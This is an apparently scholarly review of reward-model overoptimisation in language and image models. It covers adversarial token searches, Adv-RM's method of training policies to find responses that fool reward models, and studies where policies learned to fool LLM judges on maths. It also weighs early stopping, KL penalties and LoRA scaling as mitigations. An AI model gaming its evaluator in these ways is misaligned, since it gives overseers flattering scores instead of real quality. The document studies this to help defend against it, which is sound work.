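An unrestricted search over very short responses may not find anything that looks like noise. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma, including emoji and fragments of code. The highest-scoring tokens for one small Gemma model included "love", "felicity", "wonder" and "hope". A single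 token, like a three-number action, has little room for a hidden pattern. The reward models still had faults, such as overrating common tokens.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched among longer strings for ones that scored highly with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. They adapted a method for attacking chatbots and ran it for 1,000 iterations with a context of 133 tokens. The best string had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model Llama 2-chat, or roughly one chance in 10⁵⁸².

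The string was also a poor exploit. Kwa and colleagues calculate that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama 2-chat but raise the average reward by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, a policy could produce only the top-scoring 1 in 630,000 or so of Llama 2-chat's ordinary responses, which would raise the reward far more. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so better exploits may exist.

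Likelihood matters when training on samples because only responses that are sampled can be rewarded directly. Suppose one response in 1,000 lacks punctuation, the reward model scores such responses too highly, and each update raises their odds by 10%. After 73 updates, they make up about half of all responses. A string with one chance in 10⁵⁸² would never appear in a sample, so training could reach it only through a series of more likely strings that also scored well.

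#### When rare responses score extremely well

A KL penalty discourages the policy from making unlikely responses common. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential function as the error grows. Suppose a response with a score of 1,000 appears once in a billion samples. Raising its frequency to one in 1,000 adds about 1 to the average reward but only about 0.013 nats to the KL divergence. A policy can therefore get a high average score while remaining almost the same as the original model and no more useful.

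Kwa and colleagues measured rewards on 30,000 random strings and 16,000 sequences from a language model, and found them mostly consistent with light tails, where this does not happen. Starling's scores on the random strings were ambiguous. Light tails are not enough to make optimisation safe, because their positive result also requires errors to be independent of quality, which they say seems false in practice.

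### Training a language model to find bad responses

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* tests more directly whether a policy can reach adversarial text. Its method, Adv-RM, trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning to find responses on which two reward models disagree. If R₁ is the score from the model under attack and R₂ the score from the other, the policy tries to maximise

R₁ − λR₂

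provided that R₁ exceeds the average score of the original policy's responses to the same prompt. Otherwise it receives a much lower reward. Values of λ above 1 push the policy towards responses that the second reward model rates as very poor, not just less good.

The experiment compared Adv-RM with ordinary training on the target's score, continued for three times as many steps as gave the best results. An attack succeeded if the target scored the response above an alternative that an independent judge considered better. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method, and DeepSeek-R1, a language model, judged responses to 128 prompts:

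| Reward model under attack | Ordinary training, human judges | Adv-RM, human judges | Ordinary training, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% | 32% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 24% | 83% | 7% | 71% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% | 23% | 76% |

With Llama 405B as a second judge, the figures were similar except for the 70B reward model, where only 24% of Adv-RM's attacks counted as successful. The paper cautions that adversarial responses may fool language-model judges as well.

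The successful responses differed between targets. The Skywork model could give high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 340B model to text without punctuation, and the 70B model to long responses with gibberish in the middle. This gibberish is the closest thing in these results to adversarial static, and a pretrained language model learned to produce it without any search over arbitrary strings.

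Pretraining therefore doesn't make such responses unreachable, but ordinary training produced far fewer of them. A separate test with a simulated human judge used a stricter standard, counting an attack only if the judge's score fell in roughly the bottom 5% for the original policy. Ordinary training produced such attacks on 1.3% of test prompts, and Adv-RM produced them on all prompts. The responses from ordinary training were often good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting.

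This is some of the better evidence for the reach premise in text, although the runs lasted only 150 to 240 steps. The paper's main training experiments all start from the same 8-billion-parameter model, so the objective probably explains more of the difference than the architecture does. Adv-RM's success in the simulated test fell from 93% to 16% when it weighted the two reward models equally, and to zero when it no longer required a high score from the target.

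Checking responses with a second reward model could also catch many of these attacks, because attacks on the Skywork model transferred only weakly to the others and attacks on one Nemotron model did not transfer to the other. The check would miss any response that both models overrate, and optimising Adv-RM's objective cannot find those responses either.

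## Does a larger network remove the protection?

Adv-RM's main experiments used only one size of policy, so they don't show whether a larger one would exploit its evaluator more. If a small network protects its evaluator only because it has too few weights to find adversarial outputs, the protection will disappear as developers train larger ones. But "larger" can refer to any of three things:

- Network size is the total number of weights in the policy network.
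- Trainable size is the number of weights that the optimiser may change.
- The amount of optimisation is the number of training steps and how large they are.

### How each kind of scale affects σ²

Each trainable weight contributes one column to the Jacobian J. For any pattern, JJᵀ adds up the squares of how strongly each weight moves the picture along that pattern. If a developer adds weights without changing the old ones, this sum cannot shrink. The range cannot shrink either if setting the new weights to zero gives back the old network.

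Whether this weakens the protection depends on which patterns' σ² values increase. In the earlier example with two directions, σ² was 1 for the smooth direction and 0.01 for the fine one, and the network covered 3% of the fine distance in 30 steps. If extra weights double both values, it covers 5.8% in 30 steps, as the original network would in 60, so the extra size has the same effect as more optimisation. If extra weights raise only the fine value, from 0.01 to 0.1, the network covers 26% of the fine distance in 30 steps and moves no faster in the smooth direction. Convolutional generators with trainable filters seem closer to this second case, since heavy overparameterization removed their delay in fitting noise.

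However, a large pretrained model is trained separately rather than made by adding weights to a small one, so its σ² for a given pattern could be higher or lower than the small model's.

Freezing weights removes columns from J. LoRA also restricts how the remaining changes can combine. In a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, full fine-tuning changes 1,048,576 weights, whereas LoRA with rank 8 trains 16,384. LoRA normally starts with B at zero and A random. If G is the gradient with respect to the layer's weights, the first step changes the layer by

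ηGAᵀA

instead of ηG. If the eight rows of A are random perpendicular vectors of length 1, this keeps 8/1,024 of σ² on average, and the fraction is the same for smooth and fine patterns. At the start of training, LoRA therefore slows both kinds of pattern equally, and a higher learning rate can compensate.

LoRA does limit how many separate changes the network can learn. Stable Diffusion decodes a 512 by 512 picture from 16,384 values, and this one layer has the same number of trainable weights, so the weight count doesn't guarantee that any single picture is out of reach. A thousand pictures have about 16.4 million such values, which those weights could not all set independently. A small trainable part should therefore restrict exploits tailored to single pictures more than an exploit shared by all of them.

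More training steps don't change the range of outputs that a network's architecture allows, but they let training reach more of that range. If a larger network also learns faster per step, comparing networks after the same number of steps cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of more optimisation.

### Two policies against one reward model

The best-known experiment on policy size trained language models on scores alone, so the σ² formula applies to it only by analogy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. A separate reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human judges. It supplied the preference labels for training the small reward model, and its score served as the measure of true quality.

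The larger policy, five times the size of the smaller one, started with a higher true score and gained less before its peak. The true scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues thought one might expect the larger policy to exploit the reward model substantially faster. The gap between the reward model's score and the true score was also almost the same for both. Gao and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign of how far a policy exploits its reward model, so by this measure the larger policy exploited it about as much as the smaller one.

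Repeating the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter reward model gave similar results. In that version, one policy was smaller than its evaluator and the other was larger, so having more parameters than the evaluator did not seem to matter much either.

The larger policy gave a similar result at equal KL, and it also had a lower KL divergence after the same number of steps, so it was not moving faster per step. However, equal KL means only that each policy had moved equally far from its own starting point, and the larger one had a better starting point.

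Gao and colleagues call this a brief exploration and say two sizes may be too few to reveal a trend. They also warn that their results may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate an evaluator.

According to a footnote in the 2022 paper, one of its findings contradicts other internal findings and may be an artifact of the setup. That finding is that larger reward models do not need substantially less training data before they start to improve; the threshold was around 2,000 comparisons for all sizes. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) mistakenly takes the footnote to be about policy size.

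Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, cite the policy-size result as one reason for running their experiments with a single policy of 410 million parameters.

### Agents that exploited more as they grew

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that larger networks often did more harm. They trained agents to control traffic, set COVID restrictions, give insulin and play an Atari game. For each task, they wrote one formula for the true goal and at least one flawed formula to use as the training reward, for a total of nine flawed rewards. They varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

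As networks grew, true reward fell with five of the nine flawed formulas. In four of those cases it fell sharply at a certain size, as the agent switched to a different strategy. In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average journey, but training rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged a car onto the highway, slowing the traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped the car on the ramp.

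Leaving a car on the ramp can raise the average speed, as in this invented example. Suppose one car merges with 20 others on the highway and all 21 drive at 27 metres per second. If the car instead stops on the ramp and the others speed up to 30, the average speed of all 21 rises to 28.6, although one car never arrives.

Larger networks did not always behave worse. When the training reward in the Atari game was for surviving as long as possible while firing few shots, larger agents steered better, survived longer and did better at the true goal, which was to score points.

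Several differences could explain why Pan and colleagues and Gao and colleagues got different results:

- The rewards in the simulations were fixed formulas that left out or misweighted part of the goal, whereas a learned reward model makes errors of many kinds.
- The simulated agents learned from the flawed reward alone, whereas the language models had already learned from ordinary text and human demonstrations.
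- The critic was always the same size as the actor, so a larger agent also had a larger network guiding its training.
- The range of sizes was much wider, and two policy sizes can easily miss a threshold.

The larger agents also usually reached a higher training reward. They may have done more harm because they optimised the reward further, not because they exploited it more at any given reward level.

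Another traffic experiment by Pan and colleagues avoids this problem by keeping the network the same size and rounding its chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed number. As they made the rounding finer, the training reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. Coarse rounding puts a hard limit on the policy's range, as copying each pixel into a block does for an image generator. In this experiment, the limit protected the true goal. Though from only one environment, the result is good evidence that a wider range can make exploitation worse without raising the training reward.

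### Three comparisons from 2026

More recent studies have varied policy size while using language models as evaluators. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical questions. For each question, GPT-4o-mini checked the answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it judged the answer to meet. Three stronger models then checked the same criteria.

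Every 25 training iterations, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit and measured the share that all three stronger models rejected. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, it also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Because the measure is a share of new credit, collecting more credit does not by itself make a policy's result worse.

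Changing the evaluator had a much larger effect. When a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked the answers of the 7-billion-parameter policy, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. A fixed language model judged whether each solution was correct, without access to the right answer. The measure was a "fooled fraction", which is 0 if the judge accepts the same share of wrong answers as before training and 1 if it accepts them all. Four judges trained policies of both sizes:

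| Judge | Steps to a fooled fraction of 0.3, smaller policy | Steps to a fooled fraction of 0.3, larger policy | Fooled fraction in steps 101–150, smaller policy | Fooled fraction in steps 101–150, larger policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 14 | 17 | 0.975 | 0.965 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 19 | 34 | 0.834 | 0.802 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 17 | 23 | 0.816 | 0.654 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 49 | 45 | 0.374 | 0.414 |

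The larger policy took longer to fool three of the four judges. With the strongest judge, the two policies reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 at about the same time. Their fooled fractions later differed slightly, but the difference disappeared once Wang corrected errors in how a program had read the final answers. The larger policy reached 0.5 sooner with this judge, but 0.5 is just above the level at which the runs flattened out.

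How much a judge was fooled depended more on the judge than on the policy. Across the study's 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right from wrong answers before training tended to be fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The policies differed in size only threefold, and each pairing had two to four runs. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, wrote the code and computed the statistics under Wang's direction, and independent replication would be useful.

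Policy size had a clearer effect in creative writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the preferences of a 4-billion-parameter judge, and rated the stories with a separate 32-billion-parameter judge. When the training judge gave only a verdict, larger policies earned higher ratings. When the training judge wrote out its reasoning first, the largest policy reached the highest peak rating but began to decline much earlier than the others, around step 130. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of training, which lasted about 460 steps.

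Of the three results, this one best supports the view that larger networks exploit an evaluator sooner. But a policy that learns faster would also finish its useful improvement in fewer steps, and Raychev and colleagues say that their curves do not identify the mechanism. The judge that provided the ratings came from the same model family as the training judges, so it may share some of their errors.

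### A better starting point

A larger pretrained model may protect its evaluator better because it already produces good outputs more often. Gao and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their result. Training on human feedback can resemble Bayesian inference, with the starting policy as the prior, and a larger policy may be a more accurate model of what people would write.

The usual training objective with a KL penalty shows how this could work. If β is the strength of the penalty and π₀(y) is the probability of response y under the starting policy, the best policy gives y a probability proportional to

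π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose every good response has the same score and every exploit scores one point more. Before training, a small model produces 1% good responses and 0.1% exploits, while a large model produces 20% good responses and 0.1% exploits. At β = 0.25, training multiplies the ratio of exploits to good responses by e⁴, or about 55. The small model then produces about 5.5 exploits for each good response, while the large one produces about 3.7 good responses for each exploit.

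With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the odds of an exploit rise by a factor of about 22,000, and even the large model produces about 110 exploits for each good response. A better starting point therefore increases the optimisation needed for exploits to outnumber good responses, but does not prevent it.

The example assumes that both models initially produce exploits equally often. But larger models may also be better at producing convincing mistakes, and the mathematics experiment provides evidence of this. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers before training. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge then accepted 27% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and 36% of the larger one's. All four judges accepted a higher percentage of the larger policy's wrong answers.

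But the larger policy made fewer mistakes. In the first ten steps with this judge, about 51% of its answers were correct, compared with 24% of the smaller policy's. So although the larger policy's wrong answers were more likely to be accepted, wrong answers that the judge would accept made up roughly 18% of all its answers, compared with 20% for the smaller policy. The gap was wider with the two weakest judges, at about 28% for the larger policy and 35% for the smaller one.

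The same trade-off could apply to an image generator. A more capable model might turn a bear into a cat as easily as it changes the fur, which would make the intended solution easier to reach, but it might also draw more convincing fur.

### How small can the trainable part be?

LoRA trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning, but an image generator trained with it can still collapse to nearly identical pictures. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) report severe collapse with LoRA in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They trained the image generator SDXL with DRaFT on PickScore and generated six pictures of an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn. The pictures scored highly but had lost the original model's variety of poses and backgrounds.

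They argue that this follows from maximising the average reward, which is highest when all the probability for each prompt is on the best-scoring picture. Applying dropout to the reward model, as DRaFT's developers tried, doesn't help, because training then maximises a new average reward, which has its own best-scoring picture for each prompt.

Jena and colleagues conclude that reward hacking is inevitable without regularisation and does not result from deficiencies in the reward. But their proof concerns the loss of diversity. Even a perfect evaluator would lead the generator to produce a single excellent picture, so whether that picture is adversarial still depends on the evaluator's errors. The proof also assumes that the generator can represent any distribution of pictures, which requires unlimited capacity. The collapse under LoRA is more informative about real networks because LoRA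 restricts how training can change the network.

A change of very low rank can be enough to make a layer's outputs much more similar. Suppose a layer produces two perpendicular outputs of length 1, one for each of two noise samples, and the next layer rescales each output to a fixed length. If the first layer's inputs for the two samples share a feature, a rank-1 LoRA change can add the same vector to both outputs. If that vector has length 10 and is perpendicular to both outputs, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 100/101, or about 0.99. The two pictures would then probably look much more alike.

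Policies that write text can converge in a similar way. In one run by Raychev and colleagues, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated policy had the same opening line.

The rank of the LoRA matrices should matter more for exploits that differ from picture to picture. To test this, a developer could train the same generator with ranks of 1, 8 and 64, and again with all its weights trainable. The developer would need to tune the learning rate separately for each run, because a lower rank also slows training.

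Reducing the strength of a LoRA change limits how far the weights move, but not how many the optimiser can train. DRaFT's developers did this by multiplying the trained matrices by a number between 0 and 1. Jena and colleagues show that, if the loss is convex near the trained weights, this scaling has the same effect as adding a penalty for moving away from the original weights. Multiplying by ½ corresponds to a penalty of strength 1.

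The same paper also shows that using the same training settings for models of different sizes does not make the comparison fair. With a KL penalty of strength 10, SDXL produced good pictures, but the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that strength and worked best at 0.1. This does not show that larger generators are safer, because the two models differ in more than size.

### Comparing networks at the same score

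A better test would use one fixed evaluator and several generators of different sizes from the same family, pretrained on the same pictures. The experimenter would save many checkpoints from each run and compare those that reached the same score. People who did not know which generator made each picture would then judge its quality.

Larger generators should produce better pictures at the same score if a better starting point protects the evaluator, and worse ones if extra capacity mainly helps the optimiser find exploits. The comparison needs several target scores because a larger generator will probably start ahead. Suppose its pictures rate one point higher than the small generator's at a modest score, but half a point lower at a high score. Its better start would have helped at first, but exploitation would have more than cancelled that advantage at the high score.

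Running the experiment twice, once training every weight and once training the same number of LoRA weights in each generator, would separate the effect of network size from the effect of the number of trainable weights. Recording the number of steps and the KL divergence at each target score would also show how much optimisation each generator needed.

For image generators, the experimenter should also repeat the blurring test at each size. If blurring lowers the scores of larger generators more than those of smaller ones, fine detail probably accounts for more of the larger generators' scores.

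## Does early stopping prevent exploitation or postpone it?

An architecture that makes adversarial outputs slow to reach, but not unreachable, protects the evaluator only while training is short. The argument for early stopping is that training improves the outputs first and exploits the evaluator's errors later, so a developer who stops in between keeps the improvement and avoids the exploits. Early stopping works in denoising, where an untrained network fits most of a photograph before it fits the noise. In policy training, it works only if genuine improvement comes first and the developer can tell when it ends.

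### A curve with a peak

In their experiments with a large reward model in place of human judges, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the true score during reinforcement learning:

true score = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy, whose score is zero. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data.

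The slope of this curve is α − β log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the true score peaks at

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

and its value there is βd*. With invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d* = e², or about 7.4. That is a KL divergence of about 55 nats, and the true score there is about 1.48.

The curve has the same shape around its peak whatever the constants are. At c times the peak distance, the true score is c(1 − log c) times its best value:

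| Distance relative to the peak | KL divergence in the example | True score in the example | Share of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.4 | 0.88 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 13.6 | 1.25 | 85% |
| 1 | 54.6 | 1.48 | 100% |
| 2 | 218 | 0.91 | 61% |
| 2.72 | 403 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 874 | −2.28 | −155% |

Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. By this formula, stopping at half the ideal number of steps loses about 15% of the possible gain, and training for twice the ideal number loses about 39%. A developer who is unsure where the peak is should therefore err toward stopping early.

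The position of the peak depends strongly on the evaluator. Gao and colleagues found that α was nearly the same for reward models of every size, while β fell as the reward model grew. In the example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from a distance of 7.4 to 20.1, so a somewhat better evaluator allows much longer training. But a developer who believes that β is 0.15 when it is really 0.2 will stop at 20.1, by which point the policy has lost its entire gain.

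True quality peaks and then falls only if the evaluator makes a particular kind of error. Suppose the evaluator's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Outputs that score 2 points above average are then 1 point better on average. Quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls, so stopping early would only give up further improvement. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after longer answers have stopped being better.

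### Does improvement come first?

The formula is not evidence that the score rises at first, because the fitted score does so for any positive β, as −log d grows without limit when d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues say that the formula probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. However, their measured scores also rose before they fell, and so did the quality of animal pictures from a model trained with DRaFT for aesthetic score.

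Other cases do not follow this order. When programmers searched BigGAN for a cat and got a recoloured dog, the spurious gain came before any genuine one. Stopping sooner would only have left the dog closer to its original colour. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports that reward hacking can appear very early in training when the reward comes from an automatic check such as GenEval. The model drew the right objects but simplified the scene or left out the background.

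A possible counterexample with numbers comes from Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*. They trained an image model on the CLIP score alone and tracked three other learned scores. HPS and HP measure human preference, and ICT is more closely related to how well the picture matches the prompt. The changes from the original model were:

| Training steps | CLIP | ICT | HPS | HP |
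|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

Neither preference score was above its starting value at any of these checkpoints, so a developer who cared only about those two scores would have done best not to train at all. But ICT rose throughout, and in a separate test it predicted people's choices between pictures almost as well as HP did, with 87.6% accuracy against 88.5%. Whether the pictures improved before they got worse depends on which score measures their quality more accurately. Stopping after 200 steps would still have limited the damage, since by then the model had almost half of its final CLIP gain and had lost very little on the preference scores.

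An average can also hide large differences between prompts. Gao and colleagues give an example in which a small reward model picks the best of n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, it chose "A sponge", which had a true score of 0.48. With 100, it chose a description of a tornado, which it scored much higher even though the true score was −0.34. With 30,000, it chose an answer about potholes with a true score of 0.55. The true score of the chosen answer rose, fell and rose again as n increased. Because this pattern can differ between prompts, a single stopping point can be too early for some and too late for others.

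### Finding the peak

A developer cannot tell when to stop training from the evaluator's score alone. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the reward model's score kept rising after the true score had peaked, eventually growing roughly in proportion to d. The researchers could see the peak only because they used a second model to define the true score. A developer training on human preferences has no such model, and must either pay people to rate outputs during training or rely on another evaluator with different errors.

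Ba and colleagues use an outside judge to detect collapse. They collected pictures from the early stages of collapse under each reward model and had a vision-language model summarise their faults. During training, an agent based on GPT-4o looks for similar faults. When it finds them, it removes the reward model responsible and returns the generator to an earlier checkpoint. The researchers consider early detection critical because a run is hard to recover once the faults are obvious, but the first faulty pictures differ only slightly from normal ones. The agent also relies on examples of past failures, so it could miss a new kind of exploit.

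Using a trusted measure to choose a checkpoint puts some optimisation pressure on that measure too. A developer who saves 20 checkpoints from each of 50 runs and keeps the best is choosing one from 1,000, or about 10 bits of selection. Such selection is far weaker than training on the measure, but a developer who reuses the same test for years may gradually select models that exploit its errors.

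#### Stopping without a trusted measure

A stopping rule can do without a trusted measure if the developer can limit how wrong the evaluator is. A policy's average score is a weighted sum over all its possible outputs, with their probabilities as the weights. The evaluator's scores therefore define one direction in which to move the probabilities, and the true scores define another. Suppose the angle between these two directions is at most θ, and the current training step moves the probabilities at an angle φ from the evaluator's direction. The step is then at most φ + θ away from the true direction, so it cannot lower the true average as long as

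φ + θ ≤ 90°

At first, training may move the policy almost straight in the evaluator's direction. Later, because probabilities can't fall below zero, the policy has to change direction, which increases φ. If θ is 30°, the developer should stop when φ reaches 60°. Karwowski and colleagues base an early-stopping method on this kind of geometry in "Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning".

Stopping early enough to keep the guarantee gives up some real improvement. If the angle θ between evaluator and truth is 10°, but the developer can only be sure that it is below 60°, the rule ends training at φ = 30°, although improvement was guaranteed up to 80°. The larger difficulty is finding any bound on θ. A developer might estimate one for a simulated robot or game with a few hundred states. For an image generator, the two directions have an entry for every possible picture, including the adversarial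 ones, and the developer does not know the evaluator's errors on those.

### Is a KL penalty more than a delay?

Developers often use a KL penalty for the same purpose as early stopping. Liang and colleagues found that the penalty slowed the rise in reward, but that runs with and without it showed similar hacking at comparable rewards. They describe this similarity in the pictures but do not measure it. They conclude that the penalty mainly changes how long hacking takes to develop.

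Gao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for text. At any given KL divergence from the initial policy, policies trained with a KL penalty scored higher on the reward model but had no measurable advantage in true score, regardless of the penalty's strength. The penalty therefore had the same effect on true score as stopping earlier. They caution that this result may be especially sensitive to the training settings.

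A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy can permanently limit how far a policy moves. Suppose each unit of movement raises the score by 1 and the penalty for moving a distance m is 0.05m². The total, m − 0.05m², is highest at m = 10, and the policy settles there however long training continues. If the developer then makes the current policy the new reference, the policy can move another 10 units. Weakening the penalty also lets the policy move further. The limit therefore lasts if the developer accepts the score it allows, but the penalty only delays further movement if the developer keeps adjusting it until the score reaches a target.

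The GARDO experiments by He and colleagues show that two runs with the same reward can do different amounts of damage. Training with no penalty and training with GARDO's selective penalty reached the same GenEval score, but the unpenalised run ended with a much lower human preference score. GARDO also rewards variety, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

### Shrinking the change

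Clark and colleagues compared early stopping with two alternatives. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on HPSv2 and used PickScore to check whether the gains carried over to another preference model:

- For early stopping, they evaluated checkpoints from different points in the run.
- For the KL penalty, they trained several models with different penalty strengths.
- For LoRA scaling, they took the finished model and multiplied its LoRA weights by a number below 1.

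LoRA scaling worked best, but the evidence is a plot of one learned score against another. Both scores come from preference models fine-tuned from the same CLIP model, so they may share some errors.

The result is surprising if exploits come after improvements. In the earlier example with a smooth and a fine direction, stopping after 30 steps keeps nearly all of the smooth change and very little of the fine one. Halving the weights at the end of the run would keep about half of both. If DRaFT's training had separated good changes from bad ones this cleanly, early stopping should have worked better than scaling down the weights.

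One explanation is that improvement and exploitation overlapped in time. Another is that the damage grows faster than the benefit as the weights change. If the benefit is proportional to the size of the change and the damage to its square, halving the change keeps half the benefit but only a quarter of the damage. The plot is consistent with both explanations.

Scaling also lets the developer try many strengths after a single training run, whereas each KL penalty needs a separate run. Clark and colleagues multiplied the LoRA weights by 0.75 for a model trained on a combination of three rewards. But the developer still has to choose the scaling factor and cannot use the training reward to do so.

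### The same score with less damage

Since a higher score usually brings more hacking, a fair comparison of methods should hold the score fixed. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, did this for a method called Stage-Guided Per-step Optimization (SGPO). Its stages are parts of the denoising process that makes each picture, not parts of the training run. Other reinforcement-learning methods usually give every denoising step the same reward, based on the finished picture. SGPO uses three:

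- In the early steps, when the picture is mostly noise, it rewards moving away from the starting noise.
- In the middle steps, it uses the normal reward and adds a bonus for exploration when the picture is becoming a better match for the prompt.
- In the late steps, when the composition has settled, it penalises differences from the picture that the original model would have made.

Yan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each method until its Aesthetic Score was near 6.0, and then measured the pictures in 12 other ways. Some of the results were:

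| Method | Aesthetic Score | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Diversity (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 5.514 | 21.29 | 0.916 | 0.280 | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.004 | 20.99 | 0.897 | 0.266 | 0.601 |
| TDPO | 6.072 | 21.31 | 0.676 | 0.261 | 0.517 |
| B2Diff | 6.029 | 21.09 | 0.965 | 0.279 | 0.647 |
| SGPO added to DDPO | 5.967 | 21.56 | 0.998 | 0.278 | 0.653 |

DDPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, lowered all three preference scores it was not training on. Adding SGPO raised two of them above their starting values and left the third almost unchanged. SGPO came first or second on all 12 measures. Its Aesthetic Score was 0.037 lower than DDPO's, which is small compared with the gain of about 0.5 that both methods achieved.

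Stopping at a chosen score therefore does not determine how much damage training has done. The two DDPO runs used the same generator and evaluator, so the difference in damage came from how training distributed the reward over the denoising steps.

SGPO still did not prevent exploitation. When Yan and colleagues trained to higher scores, their method was largely robust below an Aesthetic Score of 7, but quality declined slightly late in training. They attribute this to "inevitable over-optimization of the reward". Liang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they combined GenEval with a human preference score. This reduced and delayed the hacking, but the shortcuts could still dominate with long enough training, so the team continues to recommend early stopping as a practical safeguard.

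### What happens after stopping?

Ba and colleagues object that early stopping halts a run before it collapses but leaves in place the two causes they identify. The first is that some reward models predict human preferences poorly. CLIP, for example, agreed with people's choices only 60.3% of the time in their test. The second is that training usually pushes every prompt towards the same target, even though the highest score a good picture can reach differs between prompts. They found this difference by generating 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts.

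Their explanation of the second cause is not fully convincing. They write the usual training loss as a constant minus the reward, and treat the constant as the shared target. But the constant disappears from the gradient, so changing it would not change the training. The concern is still reasonable, because the optimiser keeps pushing up the score for a prompt even when no real improvement is left.

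If the developer freezes the weights after stopping, an exploit that the generator has not yet learned cannot develop in its weights. For a model that is trained once and released, a well-timed stop therefore prevents exploitation, even if another thousand training steps would have led to it.

Optimisation can continue even after the weights are frozen. A developer may generate 16 outputs and show users only the one with the highest score. This adds about 1.8 nats of KL divergence, by the formula Gao and colleagues use for best-of-n selection, log n − (n − 1)/n. Liang and colleagues reuse the critic from training to steer each new picture, adding its gradient to the generator's prediction at every denoising step. Both practices raise a learned score after training, so a developer who uses either should test for exploits with it switched on.

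The delay is also much less useful when the developer changes the optimiser. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT raised the Aesthetic Score more than 200 times faster than a reinforcement-learning method. If a slower method is safe for 2,000 steps, one that is 200 times faster might reach the same point in 10. A limit on KL divergence also does not carry over from one method to another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n selection for the same amount of optimisation, and they warn against using KL to compare different methods. They also point out that a very small but well-aimed change to a policy could substantially alter its behaviour while staying within a small KL limit.

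### Refreshing the evaluator

Developers who want to keep improving a model have to resume training eventually. A common proposal is to alternate limited optimisation with new human feedback. The evaluator then needs to be accurate only on outputs close to the current policy's, and each round of labels covers the kinds of outputs the policy has just begun to produce.

Gao and colleagues extended their formula to this case. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If every round has the same α and β and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

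true score = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The peak moves from d* to kd*, and the best score also becomes k times as high. With the invented values used earlier, four rounds would raise the best true score from 1.48 to 5.9. Each round still has its own peak at distance d*, so the developer must stop at the right time in every round. Gao and colleagues say the formula can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds.

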